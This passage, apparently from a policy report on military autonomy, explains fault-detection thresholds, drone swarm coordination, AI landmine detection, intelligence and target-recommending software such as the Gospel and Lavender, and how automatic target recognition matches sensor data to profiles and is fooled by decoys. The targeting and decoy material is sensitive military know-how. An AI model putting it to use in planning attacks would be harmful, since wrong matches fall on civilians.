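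The next table applies these formulas to a sensor that takes ten samples a second, or 36,000 an hour, and to a fault that shifts the residual by three standard deviations.

| Threshold | False alarms per sample | False alarms per hour | Chance that one sample reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4.6% | 1,638 | 84% |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 97 | 50% |
| 4σ | 0.006% | 2 | 16% |

With a three-sigma threshold, a healthy sensor produces about 97 false alarms an hour, more than any operator could tolerate. Raising the threshold to four sigma cuts this to about two, but each sample then has only a 16 per cent chance of revealing a real fault.

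Requiring several alarms in a row usually works better. If the noise is independent from sample to sample, the chance that three consecutive samples all exceed three sigma is 0.0027³, or about 2 in 100 million. At 36,000 samples an hour, that is about one false alarm every 1,400 hours. But the software detects faults more slowly. For the fault in the table, the average wait rises from 0.2 seconds to 1.4 seconds, which is seldom a problem.

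The delay can be serious for a smaller fault. If a fault shifts the residual by only one standard deviation, a single sample exceeds the threshold about 2.3 per cent of the time. It then takes an average of about 2.4 hours for three samples in a row to exceed it, which is longer than many drones can fly.

The calculation also holds only if successive residuals are independent. A gust of wind lasts longer than a tenth of a second and can push several consecutive residuals over the threshold. False alarms may therefore be much more frequent than one in 1,400 hours, so engineers have to measure the rate in flight instead of relying on the formula.

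More sensors also mean more false alarms. An aircraft with a thousand such channels would have one about every 85 minutes, even with the three-in-a-row rule. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* considers a system with 100,000 channels, each tested by software once a second. Designers using a simple threshold would have to set it at about 6.8 standard deviations to limit false alerts to one every ten days, which would make slowly developing faults hard to detect. The paper recommends layers of tests instead: fixed limits for immediate dangers, rules about persistence and rate of change to protect components, combinations of sensors for diagnosis, and comparisons across a whole fleet to forecast failures.

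*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) applied statistical methods from particle physics to vibrations from a six-rotor drone with slightly chipped blades. The method compares how well a model of a healthy drone and a model of a damaged one fit the data. With the threshold set to catch 80 per cent of damage, it gave false alarms in 20.4 per cent of healthy cases, compared with 55.1 per cent for CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time. Raising the detection rate to 95 per cent increased the new method's false-alarm rate to 69.4 per cent.

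The same paper reports much better figures elsewhere, which are hard to reconcile with these. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the system caught 93 per cent of cases with 10 per cent blade damage and 81.2 per cent of those with 5 per cent damage. Even by these better figures, it missed nearly one in five of the slightly damaged blades. The researchers considered a 20 per cent false-alarm rate acceptable for monitoring because a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. That rate is reasonable if an alarm only prompts a mechanic to inspect a blade after landing, but such alarms would be a poor basis for an automatic emergency landing.

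### Finding out which part has failed

Detecting a fault is of limited use if the machine cannot tell which part is faulty. A drone with a broken airspeed sensor may be able to ignore the reading and carry on, but one with a failing engine should land. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone navigation faults, also argues that a drone has to identify a fault before it can choose the right recovery manoeuvre.

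Engineers isolate faults by calculating several residuals, each designed to respond to some faults and not others. Suppose a drone can predict its speed in three ways, each of which leaves out a different one of its three sensors. If one sensor is faulty, the two predictions that use it will look wrong, so the faulty sensor can be identified as the one left out of the remaining prediction.

*UAV-SEAD* mentions two kinds of sensor fault that are particularly hard to detect. A "stuck" sensor keeps giving the same reading. In steady flight the true value hardly changes, so the residual stays small until the aircraft turns or climbs. A "drifting" sensor moves away from the true value so gradually that no single sample looks suspicious. If the software also uses that sensor to update its predictions, they can drift along with it and hide the fault.

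The fielded systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen could find information about in 2017 seemed to detect only basic or external problems. The SW-4, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, could recognise engine failure, loss of its data link and a dangerous airflow state in which a helicopter sinks through its own downwash. Self-repair was still experimental. Researchers had built robots from identical modules, and these robots could eject a broken module and replace it with a spare, but weapon systems rarely consist of identical parts.

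### Managing power and predicting failures

Power management starts with an estimate of how much energy the machine has left and how much it needs to get home. Suppose a drone that flies at 20 metres per second is 12 kilometres from base. It needs ten minutes to return in still air, but twenty against a headwind of 10 metres per second. A rule that sends it back when it has fifteen minutes of battery left would work in still air, but the drone would run out of power before reaching base in that headwind. The software therefore has to keep updating its estimates of the wind and of the energy left in the battery, which delivers less when it is old or cold.

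A machine can easily recharge itself at a fixed dock, as cheap household robots do. Autonomous refuelling in the air is much harder, because two aircraft have to hold their positions very close together. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of it only in advanced demonstrators such as the American X-47B.

Predictive maintenance uses data about a machine's condition to forecast when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. The U.S. Air Force's *PANDA*, a page about its maintenance software, defines two methods that the service uses. One predicts failures from the past failures of a type of component, and the other uses sensor data from a particular aircraft to detect a component that is getting worse. For example, the failure history might show that a pump usually lasts 2,000 hours, while the sensors might show that one aircraft's pump is already vibrating too much at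 1,200.

The C-130J transport aircraft shows why good fault isolation matters. Roza (2026), in *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance*, reports that the Air Force did not pay for access to detailed system data when it first bought the aircraft, because it believed the C-130J could essentially diagnose itself. But the aircraft produced errors that its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had not predicted. Mechanics received the equivalent of a car's "check engine" light, so they replaced one likely part after another until the problem went away, a practice they called "swaptronics". In one case, they replaced every part in a system.

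Airmen then developed software that reads the aircraft's fault data, identifies which part failed and why, and forecasts when the failure might happen again. Roza puts the savings so far at $180 million.

*Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, gives more detailed results. After 18 months of predictive maintenance on its amphibious assault vehicles, the Marine Corps reported 32 per cent less downtime, 69 per cent fewer maintenance hours and 6 per cent more availability. The Army reported that over six years it spent 12 per cent less on parts for Apache helicopters, 23 per cent less for Chinooks and 16 per cent less for Black Hawks.

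The services also gave GAO examples of individual faults that monitoring had detected. Sensors on an Apache detected a problem in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and an Army commander thought the detection may have saved two lives. On a Marine Corps truck, condition monitoring found a fault serious enough for a dashboard warning, although the warning light had not come on.

These figures deserve some caution because the services reported them from limited use. GAO found that the services generally lacked measures to separate the effect of predictive maintenance from other causes, and that maintenance staff had attributed the improvements to it based on their own knowledge. No service was regularly replacing parts because of a forecast. GAO recommended that each service set measurable goals. By January 2026 only the Navy had done so to GAO's satisfaction, and the recommendations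 for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps were still open.

GAO also left uncrewed weapon systems out of its review, so its results come from vehicles with people aboard who can notice a strange noise or smell, while a drone has only its sensors to reveal a fault. In October 2026, the Air Force had barely begun to plan the upkeep of its new combat drones, according to *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (Harper, 2026).

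### Coordinating a group

A group of machines needs a way to decide which of them does what. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe four arrangements, which they took from Scharre's earlier work on swarms.

Under central control, every machine sends its data to a single planner, which gives each one its orders. Because the planner has all the information, it can find a good plan quickly. But this exchange requires a lot of radio capacity, and the group stops working properly if jamming cuts the connection. A hierarchy is a variation in which squad leaders each control a few machines and take orders from a planner above them.

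Machines can also agree among themselves by voting or by holding an auction. Suppose three drones have to search three fields. Each drone calculates how long it would take to reach each field and broadcasts the times as bids, and each field goes to the lowest bidder that is still free. If one drone crashes, the other two bid again for its field. This method needs less radio capacity than central control and keeps working when drones are lost. However, the group may need several rounds to find the best plan, and a drone that misses a message may search a field another has already taken.

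In the fourth arrangement, each machine reacts to its neighbours by simple rules, such as keeping a set distance and matching their direction, without negotiating with them. A group pattern emerges from these reactions, as in a flock of birds. If the machines can see one another, they need no radio messages that an enemy could jam. But there is no written plan for the group, so it is hard for an operator to check in advance where it will go.

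Military planners seemed to prefer decentralised control for swarms because it copes better with large numbers of machines and with losses. In 2016 the US Defense Department released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets and flew them as a decentralised swarm. In another test that year, one person supervised 13 uncrewed boats that surrounded and harassed a vessel. However, every swarm in the SIPRI dataset was still being developed or demonstrated, and none had been shown to work against an enemy trying to deceive or jam it.

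Flying in formation, as the American combat drones did in November 2026, is the most mature kind of coordination, because each aircraft mainly has to keep a set distance from the others. KSE Institute reports that forces in Ukraine field drones with "swarm intelligence" and coordinated strikes. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI improved specific functions such as navigation and target recognition, but that the systems typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target independently. The reports of swarms should therefore not be taken to mean that groups of drones fight by themselves.

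Machines must communicate to coordinate unless they use only the flocking method. Ukrainian firms have responded to jamming with modems that can use several frequency bands, antennas that send a narrow beam, satellite links, and networks in which radios relay each other's messages.

A faulty machine can also mislead the rest of the group, for instance by broadcasting a wrong position. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) applies the residual test to this problem. Each vehicle checks its own residual against a threshold, and the network cuts off the one whose sensor appears to be faulty. However, cutting off a vehicle may break the network. If three drones pass messages along a line, removing the middle one leaves the other two unable to communicate. Designers therefore add spare links so that the remaining vehicles stay connected.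 A false alarm is more serious here than one that only takes up an operator's attention, because the group loses a healthy vehicle.

### How people control operational tasks

People mostly control operational tasks by setting limits before the machine starts. An operator may fix the area, route, altitude and speed, and the software chooses only within those limits. The limits matter most for machines that nobody supervises directly. Boulanin and Verbruggen found three kinds: machines that carry out programmed manoeuvres in familiar places; surveillance systems in places where communication is difficult, such as under water; and missiles and combat drones built to strike where communication is impossible. For a submarine drone that is out of contact for weeks, the limits set at launch are almost the only control anyone has over it.

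Where a link exists, a person usually supervises by exception, which means the machine runs by itself and alerts them only when something is out of the ordinary. All the systems with health management in the SIPRI dataset worked under remote control or human supervision, and the automation was meant to reduce the work of operators and mechanics. People have a larger role in predictive maintenance, since the software makes a forecast and a mechanic decides whether to replace the part.

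Supervision by exception depends on the quality of the alarms. If each of the 13 boats in the American test had carried one sensor with the plain three-sigma threshold described above, the person in charge would have received a false alarm about every three seconds. People who receive false alarms that often soon ignore all alarms. The choice of threshold therefore affects how much control a person has in practice, even though it looks like a technical detail.

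For larger groups, Scharre suggested several ways to divide the work. An operator might write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, or set only a goal and let the swarm decide how to achieve it. If one person could not manage the whole group, several might share the job, with one watching the machines' health, another setting goals and another approving risky actions. All of these arrangements count as supervision, but they give people quite different amounts of influence.

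A lost-link rule lets people control a machine when they can no longer send it commands. They have to decide beforehand how long it should wait for a signal and what it should do then, and the right answer depends on the mission. Returning home is sensible for a surveillance drone over empty country, but the direct way back may cross an airliner's flight path or an enemy's air defences. An armed drone that continues after losing its link needs tighter limits on where it may go than one that turns round.

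Testing has to show that the machine will stay within these limits when conditions are bad. For fixed rules, engineers can list the cases in advance: no GPS, a false GPS signal, no radio, a strong headwind, a stuck sensor, and then several of these at once. Systems that learn from data are harder to test because nobody can list every situation in which they might behave differently, and Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that these systems would need new verification methods.

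Software for operational tasks can receive less attention than it needs because the tasks seem harmless. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, described AI for logistics and equipment maintenance as "relatively safe" and argued that the US military undervalued it. They also found that the descriptions of most US military research programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention safety or security attributes such as robustness or reliability. An error in maintenance software that advises a mechanic may waste a spare part. An error in navigation software can send an armed drone to the wrong place, so this software needs stricter tests, including flights under jamming and over ground that has changed since it was surveyed.

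## Mission tasks that gather information: detecting explosives and analysing intelligence

Finding a buried mine, or picking a rocket launcher out of hours of drone video, is a mission task when it is the machine's job, even though the machine applies no force. People respond to a mine detector's alarm by digging, taking another route or, in some settings, opening fire, whereas a drone's estimate of its own position is mostly used by its autopilot.

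In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for UNIDIR, Grand-Clément (2023) called such work "upstream" because it comes before the "downstream" tasks of selecting and engaging a target. Her list of 18 upstream tasks includes logistics and training as well as information gathering. She argued that upstream tasks affect downstream ones, and that governments may find upstream tasks easier to automate because the automation is less visible.

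### From sensor to map

Humanitarian deminers call their overall process land release. *Land Release Research Agenda* (Rabie and Basto, 2026), written for the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, describes its stages. A non-technical survey team interviews residents and studies records and images without entering the suspected area. A technical survey team goes in with detectors, machines or dogs to confirm where the contamination is. Clearance teams then search the ground systematically and remove or destroy what they find.

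The standard sensor is still the handheld metal detector. Its coil produces a changing magnetic field, which makes small currents flow in any nearby metal, and the detector picks up the field from those currents. It reacts to nails as well as mines. Rabie and Basto report up to 100 false alarms for each real item, and deminers often have to dig up every one by hand. Many modern mines are mostly plastic and contain very little metal, and iron-rich soil can hide their weak signals.

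Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the soil and records the echoes from places where the material changes. It can therefore detect plastic, but stones and roots also produce echoes, and wet clay weakens the signal. Detectors that combine radar with a metal detector have cut false alarms to about 40 per item in coarse, dry soil. In worse soil there may still be 100 to 1,000 for every mine, and the combined detectors can cost ten times as much as ordinary ones. Thermal cameras rely on a mine warming and cooling at a different speed from the soil around it. Visual cameras are cheap and light, but they show only what lies on the surface.

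*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compared these sensors on a test field in Oklahoma containing 143 items of explosive ordnance. Baur built the field for this purpose as part of the doctoral thesis *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection* (2025).

| Sensor | What it was looking for | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual camera on a drone | Items on the surface | 94.8% |
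| Handheld metal detector or magnetometer | Buried items containing iron | Over 95% |
| Handheld metal detector or magnetometer | Buried plastic items | Under 10% |
| Ground radar on a cart | Buried plastic items | 55.6% |
| Ground radar on a drone | Buried plastic items | 18.2% |

No single sensor did well on everything. Even the camera's result is weaker than it looks, because only 45.4 per cent of the targets were distinctive enough to identify uniquely. The test conditions were also favourable. According to the Demining Research Community, the non-profit group that organised the tests, the visual cameras flew at 12 metres and the drone carrying the radar flew at half a metre. Few minefields are flat and open enough for a drone to fly that low.

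The next step is to interpret the data. For camera images, engineers train a classifier on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each mine. Given a new picture, the classifier draws its own boxes and gives each a score for how closely the contents resemble a mine. It reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the classifier detects more mines but also mistakes more stones for mines.

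Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines in Ukraine, has used software of this kind since December 2023. Kyaw Lin Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* describes the process. A drone photographs the area in overlapping passes, and the software joins the pictures into a map and marks each suspected item with its coordinates. A staff member then labels every mark as confirmed, suspected or removed. The survey team combines the remaining marks with other evidence, such as craters, trenches and residents' accounts, and draws a boundary around the hazardous area. People then decide whether to send a clearance team or keep everyone out for the time being.

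In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that operators of bomb-disposal robots usually destroyed the explosive device by remote control. The exception they named was an Israeli system, the Counter IED and Mine Suite, which could do everything from detection to destruction by itself.

### How well the software finds mines

A detector that works in one country may fail in another. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) used replicas and inert mines to train 35 versions of object-detection software to find two kinds of small surface mine. All the training pictures came from Italy. They then tested the software on other Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States, where the ground, the camera angles and the look of the mines were different. The results for three of the 35 versions follow.

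| Detector | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, US | Alarms that were real, Italy | Alarms that were real, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |

A buyer who had seen only the Italian results might well have chosen YOLOv12-Small, which had the best overall accuracy score there but missed most of the mines in the American pictures. D-FINE-XLarge made almost no false alarms in the American pictures, so an operator who judged it by its alarms would have thought it excellent, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the mines.

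RF-DETR-Large handled the change best but still missed about a third. The percentages are based on appearances in pictures, and one mine can appear in several, so a drone that passes over the same spot repeatedly might find a larger share of the mines. But detection could be harder in a real minefield, with other types of mine, taller grass and items half covered by soil.

The same researchers found that the original labels in this widely used set of pictures were poor. Labellers had missed mines, marked other objects as mines and, in the American pictures, swapped the names of the two types. Correcting the swap alone raised one family of detectors' average score on the American pictures by about 25 percentage points, so some of the apparent failure in a new country was due to mislabelling.

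Kyaw Lin Htut's study tested the software in real survey work by comparing the productivity of two Norwegian People's Aid teams in Ukraine over about six weeks in August and September 2025. One team used AI to analyse its drone images and the other worked without it. The team with AI identified more than twice as much confirmed hazardous area per hour of work, but it did not complete its tasks significantly faster.

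The study also attributes up to 2.85 times greater "accuracy" to AI, defining accuracy as the share of assigned land that a team classed as confirmed hazardous area. But the two teams surveyed different villages, and a team assigned more heavily mined villages would also have a higher share. The study is decent evidence that the software helps survey teams find ordnance. It did not measure how many items the software missed or how many of its alarms were false, so it cannot be used to judge whether an unmarked field is safe.

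### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when mines are rare. Suppose a team divides an area into 100,000 cells and one cell in a thousand contains a mine. The detector finds 95 per cent of the mines and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of the empty cells.

- Of the 100 mined cells, the detector flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 99,900 empty cells, it wrongly flags 1,998 and correctly passes 97,902.
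- There are 2,093 alarms in total, of which 95, or about 4.5 per cent, are real.
- The detector passes 97,907 cells as clear, of which 5 are mined, or about one in 20,000.

For any detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and share of mined cells *p*, the general formulas are:

- chance that an alarm is real = *dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]
- chance that a "clear" cell is mined = (1 − *d*)*p* / [(1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)]

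The share of mined cells, called the base rate, matters as much as the quality of the detector. In the next table, only the base rate changes.

| Mined cells | Alarms that are real | "Clear" cells still mined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 196,000 |

This is one reason to be careful with the American results for RF-DETR-Large. About 88 per cent of its alarms were real, but the test pictures averaged nearly one mine each (3,856 in 4,436 pictures). It raised roughly 80 false alarms per thousand pictures. If only one picture in a thousand showed a mine and the false alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

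The effect also appears in measured data. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026), the same research group tested detectors on images from a drone camera that records 272 narrow bands of colour. The matched filter achieved 0.994 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen mine pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen background pixel. But across an image of nearly six million pixels, its average precision was only 0.043. Average precision reflects the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all thresholds.

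When the researchers cropped the image to the small part containing the mines they were looking for, average precision rose to 0.523, while the first measure stayed at 0.994. The method was the same, but the crop removed most of the empty ground and some survey markers that the method had repeatedly misclassified as mines. A demining team could spend nearly all its time on false alarms with a method that its manufacturer had truthfully advertised as scoring 0.994.

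### Checking the "clear" verdict

A false alarm wastes a deminer's time and effort, while a missed mine can kill the next person to walk there. The five missed mines in the worked example are therefore more dangerous than the 1,998 false alarms, though less conspicuous. If each cell is a square metre, the land that the detector marks as clear still contains about one mine in every two hectares, a risk that few farmers would knowingly take.

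Human reviewers usually check the alarms rather than the pictures the software left unmarked. In the procedure that Kyaw Lin Htut describes, the reviewer examines the points the software has marked. This removes false alarms, but a careless reviewer can also dismiss a real mine, and the review cannot find a mine the software never marked. To find those, someone has to look at the unmarked pictures, as staff did frame by frame before they had the software.

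This usually does little harm, because a hazardous area gets a technical survey and clearance before anyone uses it. The risk is greater where a survey team finds no evidence of explosives, because the team then recommends that Ukraine's authorities remove the site from the national database, and no clearance team comes. The survey team relies on interviews and other evidence as well as drone pictures, so the software does not make this decision alone. Still, a second check would save the most lives at this stage. Lekhak and colleagues recommend using camera detection to decide where people should look first, and advise against using it to declare land safe.

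Random checks of the "clear" cells would need a very large sample. By a standard statistical rule, searchers who thoroughly check *n* cells and find nothing can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming that the rate is below one in 20,000 would therefore take about 60,000 cells, more than half the area in the example.

Measuring the detector's misses directly is much cheaper. A team can hide dummy mines in the ground before the drone flies and count how many the software finds. If it finds all of 59 dummies, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the detection rate is at least 95 per cent for mines of that type in that terrain. The result is weak evidence of how well the software would detect another type of mine, or mines in the same field after the grass has grown. Baur's thesis partly addresses the problem of grass with a model that uses the height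 and cover of the vegetation to predict how many items the software will miss.

A second sensor can find some of what the first one missed if it works differently. If two detectors each missed 5 per cent of mines independently, they would both miss only 0.25 per cent. Two metal detectors would both miss far more than that, because if one misses a plastic mine, the other probably will too.

Armies face the same asymmetry but have less time. The British Army has tested an AI drone for finding mines, and Army Recognition's *British Army Tests AI Drone for Landmine Detection* (2026) notes that false alarms slow an advance and a single miss can kill. Delay is also dangerous for troops under fire, so a commander may reasonably accept a less thorough search of one narrow lane than a farmer would accept for a field.

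### Analysing intelligence

Intelligence software follows much the same steps with a wider range of data. The data comes from sensors or intercepted messages, and a program picks out whatever matches a stored rule or learned pattern and sends the result to an analyst or another machine.

The examples that Boulanin and Verbruggen gave in 2017 were fairly simple. An American robot that patrolled warehouses assigned a threat score to each intrusion. A sensor for the ScanEagle drone detected objects at sea by distinguishing them from water, without recognising what they were. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, calculates where each one will land and may advise against intercepting those that threaten nothing important. This advice resembles a "clear" verdict on a minefield because an error would let a dangerous rocket through, but the crew has only seconds to check it.

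Newer products combine many sources. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, which uses satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. It can alert analysts when the data meet a condition they have set, and analysts can ask it questions in plain English. Another American company, Primer, sells software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it. A harmless local expression could mislead Primer's software, but not software that looks for vehicles in photographs. Much of what outsiders know about these products comes from the companies' marketing.

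Software that filters information also affects which information never reaches people. Israeli military documents that *Haaretz* obtained in 2026 describe a program aboard Hermes drones that classifies camera footage and determines whether to send it to commanders or troops. An analyst can correct a mistake in the footage that arrives, but may never learn of the mistake if the program discards a picture of civilians sheltering beside a target.

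### Software that recommends targets

Decision-support systems attract the most criticism when they recommend whom or what to attack. A person still makes the formal decision, so these systems fall outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. The best-known examples are two systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023.

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to Wood and colleagues, it processes drone footage, intercepted communications and data on the movements of individuals and groups, and Israel says a person must approve every strike. It was already in use in the May 2021 war. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military at the time, said it produced 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza previously.

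Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with *The Guardian*. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of the reports, the software scored people on factors such as their phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and how often they moved house, and the highest scores marked people for possible attack. The officers said it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By their account, the military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it 90 per cent accurate. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and said, "I had zero added-value as a human." Another defended the practice, arguing that in wartime nobody has time to examine every junior militant carefully and that some error is acceptable.

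The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said others were based on a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

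The two accounts differ over what the software did as well as how people used it. The officers described a program that ranked people by suspicion, while the military described one that helps analysts look things up. Both accounts of human review could be true, because a directive can require an independent examination that a hurried officer reduces to 20 seconds. Most of what is public about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with the officers, so it is hard to say how common the 20-second check was. Whether or not it is called a database, the software performs a targeting task if it ranks people for attack, but not if it only retrieves records.

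After the 2021 war, a review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found a separate weakness in the Gospel's data, which covered targets but lacked examples of non-targets because analysts had discarded the intelligence they rejected. Software trained mainly on confirmed targets has little from which to learn what an ordinary house or an innocent person's phone records look like, and its developers would have trouble measuring its false-alarm rate.

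The United States is giving its own forces similar tools. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir recently delivered two vehicles called Titan to the US Army. Each is a truck that takes in data from several kinds of source and uses AI to support targeting without a connection to the cloud. Little is public about what the software does, so outsiders cannot tell whether it only arranges information for a targeting officer or also proposes what to strike.

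An older American case shows how the base rate affects a search for people. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an allegation that the United States used machine learning to search the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. Nobody knows how many couriers there were, but suppose there were 1,000. A program that flagged one in every thousand innocent people would flag about 55,000 of them. Even if it also found every courier, more than 98 per cent of the people on its list would be innocent.

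### From a clearance team to an attack planner

Wood and colleagues note that intelligence software and target-recommending software can make the same mistakes. The difference is how people use the output. One of Boulanin and Verbruggen's examples is an acoustic sensor that shows soldiers where a shot came from. It had a reported accuracy of 94 per cent. If it points to the wrong house, the soldiers lose a little time if they take cover but may kill the family inside if they fire back.

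The same applies to the mine-detection figures. If the 100,000 cells were buildings, one in a thousand held weapons, and the software again found 95 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest, it would produce the same 2,093 alarms, 1,998 of them false. A clearance team would respond to the false alarms by digging in harmless places, but an attack planner who acted on every alarm would bomb 1,998 harmless buildings.

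| | Clearance team | Attack planner |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Wasted digging | An attack on the wrong building or person |
| Miss | A mine left for somebody to step on | A real target left in place, which may endanger troops or civilians later |
| Where human checking matters most | Before declaring land clear | Before accepting a target |

The check therefore has to happen where the information is used, and it has to be strict. Suppose analysts correctly reject 90 per cent of the false alarms and keep 95 per cent of the real ones. The list would then contain about 200 wrong buildings and about 90 right ones, so more than two-thirds of the attacks would hit the wrong place. If analysts reject 99 per cent of the false alarms, about 20 wrong buildings remain, or 18 per cent of the list. Analysts need separate evidence, such as data from a different sensor or a witness's account, and enough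 time to weigh it, because they are unlikely to reject that many false alarms by looking again at the picture that misled the software.

Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy means something different from the same figure in demining. A clearance team would be very pleased if nine out of ten alarms were real mines. If one in ten of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list was wrong, 3,700 people should not have been on it. The 90 per cent figure also came from a sample, and the public reports do not describe how the military chose the sample or what it counted as correct.

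### How people control information tasks

People usually control these tasks by reviewing the output. An analyst may examine every result, as Norwegian People's Aid staff do with marks on a map, or supervise by exception, as a guard does when a patrol robot reports an intruder. With both methods, people review only what the software reports, not what it misses.

The threshold affects control here, as it does in fault detection, and should depend on what the system is used for. Lekhak and colleagues set theirs to best balance missed mines against false alarms, which is reasonable for comparing detectors, but they advise field teams to choose according to the risk. A demining team would normally set a low threshold and accept more digging, while an attack planner would need a high one and accept missing some targets.

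Authorities can also restrict where people use a detector. International mine-action standards have recently begun to cover remote sensing from drones and satellites, but Rabie and Basto report that no test procedures are commonly accepted yet, which makes national authorities slow to approve the equipment. Accuracy dropped sharply between Italy and the United States, so these authorities are probably right to ask for local tests.

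Records matter most when information passes from one user to another. Norwegian People's Aid can export each point with its coordinates and a picture, so a clearance team can see why the software marked it. If an artillery unit receives only the coordinates, a "suspected" item may look as certain as a confirmed one. Grand-Clément reported doubts about whether "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate, applies to upstream tasks that people consider low-risk. An analyst who labels a drone image may not know that a targeting officer will use it, so a risk rating given when the software was bought can be out of date when somebody acts on the result.

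## Mission tasks that apply force: identifying, selecting and engaging targets

Software such as the Gospel recommends a target, and a person at least formally decides whether to attack it. Some weapons can recognise a target and attack it without anyone approving the attack, so a false match leads to a wrong attack unless somebody stops it. Most of these weapons defend against incoming missiles and shells, but during 2026 evidence emerged that Russia had used drones that select their own targets on the ground.

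### Detecting, identifying, tracking, selecting and engaging

Writers on autonomous weapons often list these five steps without defining them, which makes it hard to say what a particular machine does by itself. The table gives working definitions, using a drone over a road as the example.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Registering that something is there | The camera picks up a warm object |
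| Identifying | Working out what kind of thing it is | Software classifies the object as a tank |
| Tracking | Following the same object over time | Software keeps hold of the tank as it passes behind trees |
| Selecting | Choosing this object as the one to attack | Software picks one of three tanks |
| Engaging | Applying force to it | The drone dives into the tank |

Each step can go wrong even if the previous one went right. A machine may detect a tractor but identify it as a tank. It may identify a tank correctly, but if the tank passes a tractor behind trees, the tracking software may start following the tractor instead. Selecting an object as a target is a commitment to attack it, but tracking it is not. Air-defence radars, for example, routinely track airliners. A person can select the target and leave the engagement to a machine, as a pilot does by choosing an enemy aircraft and firing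 a homing missile at it.

Identification also varies in precision, from "vehicle" to "tank" to a particular model. Stop Killer Robots describes the Drone 40, a small Australian munition that can reportedly recognise the radar profile of a T-72 tank. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so recognising the model would not show which side a tank belonged to.

### Matching sensor data to a target profile

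Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that looks for targets in sensor data. Engineers invented it in the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the systems in service in 2017 still worked on the same principle. Before a mission, people store a target profile, the set of features that the system will treat as marking a target. The software measures those features in the sensor data and reports a match if they are close enough to the profile.

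ATR systems often recognise tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound. Kongsberg, a Norwegian manufacturer, says that operators of its Naval Strike Missile use a partly automated process to turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models. The missile's infrared sensor then looks for details that reveal a ship's class.

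If several objects match the target types that people set beforehand, the software ranks them by rules that people also set beforehand. It can't add a new target type during the mission, and it doesn't assess whether an attack is justified. If it doesn't attack a bus, that is only because the bus doesn't match a target type.

Newer systems learn the profile from labelled pictures, as mine-detection software does. This profile is a large set of numbers rather than a written list, so it is hard to check which features the program relies on. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on muddy ground, mud may have become part of the profile.

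In 2017, machine learning for automatic target recognition was still experimental. By March 2025, according to CSIS, Ukrainian firms were training small models on small datasets because such models run on cheap onboard chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. The distance at which drones could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

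### Why decoys, clutter and new conditions cause errors

A decoy works because the software checks whether an object's features match a target profile. If the profile consists of shape and height, a dummy tank with the right shape and height will match. Engineers can add heat to the profile, which makes a convincing dummy harder to build, but a real tank with a cold engine may then fail to match.

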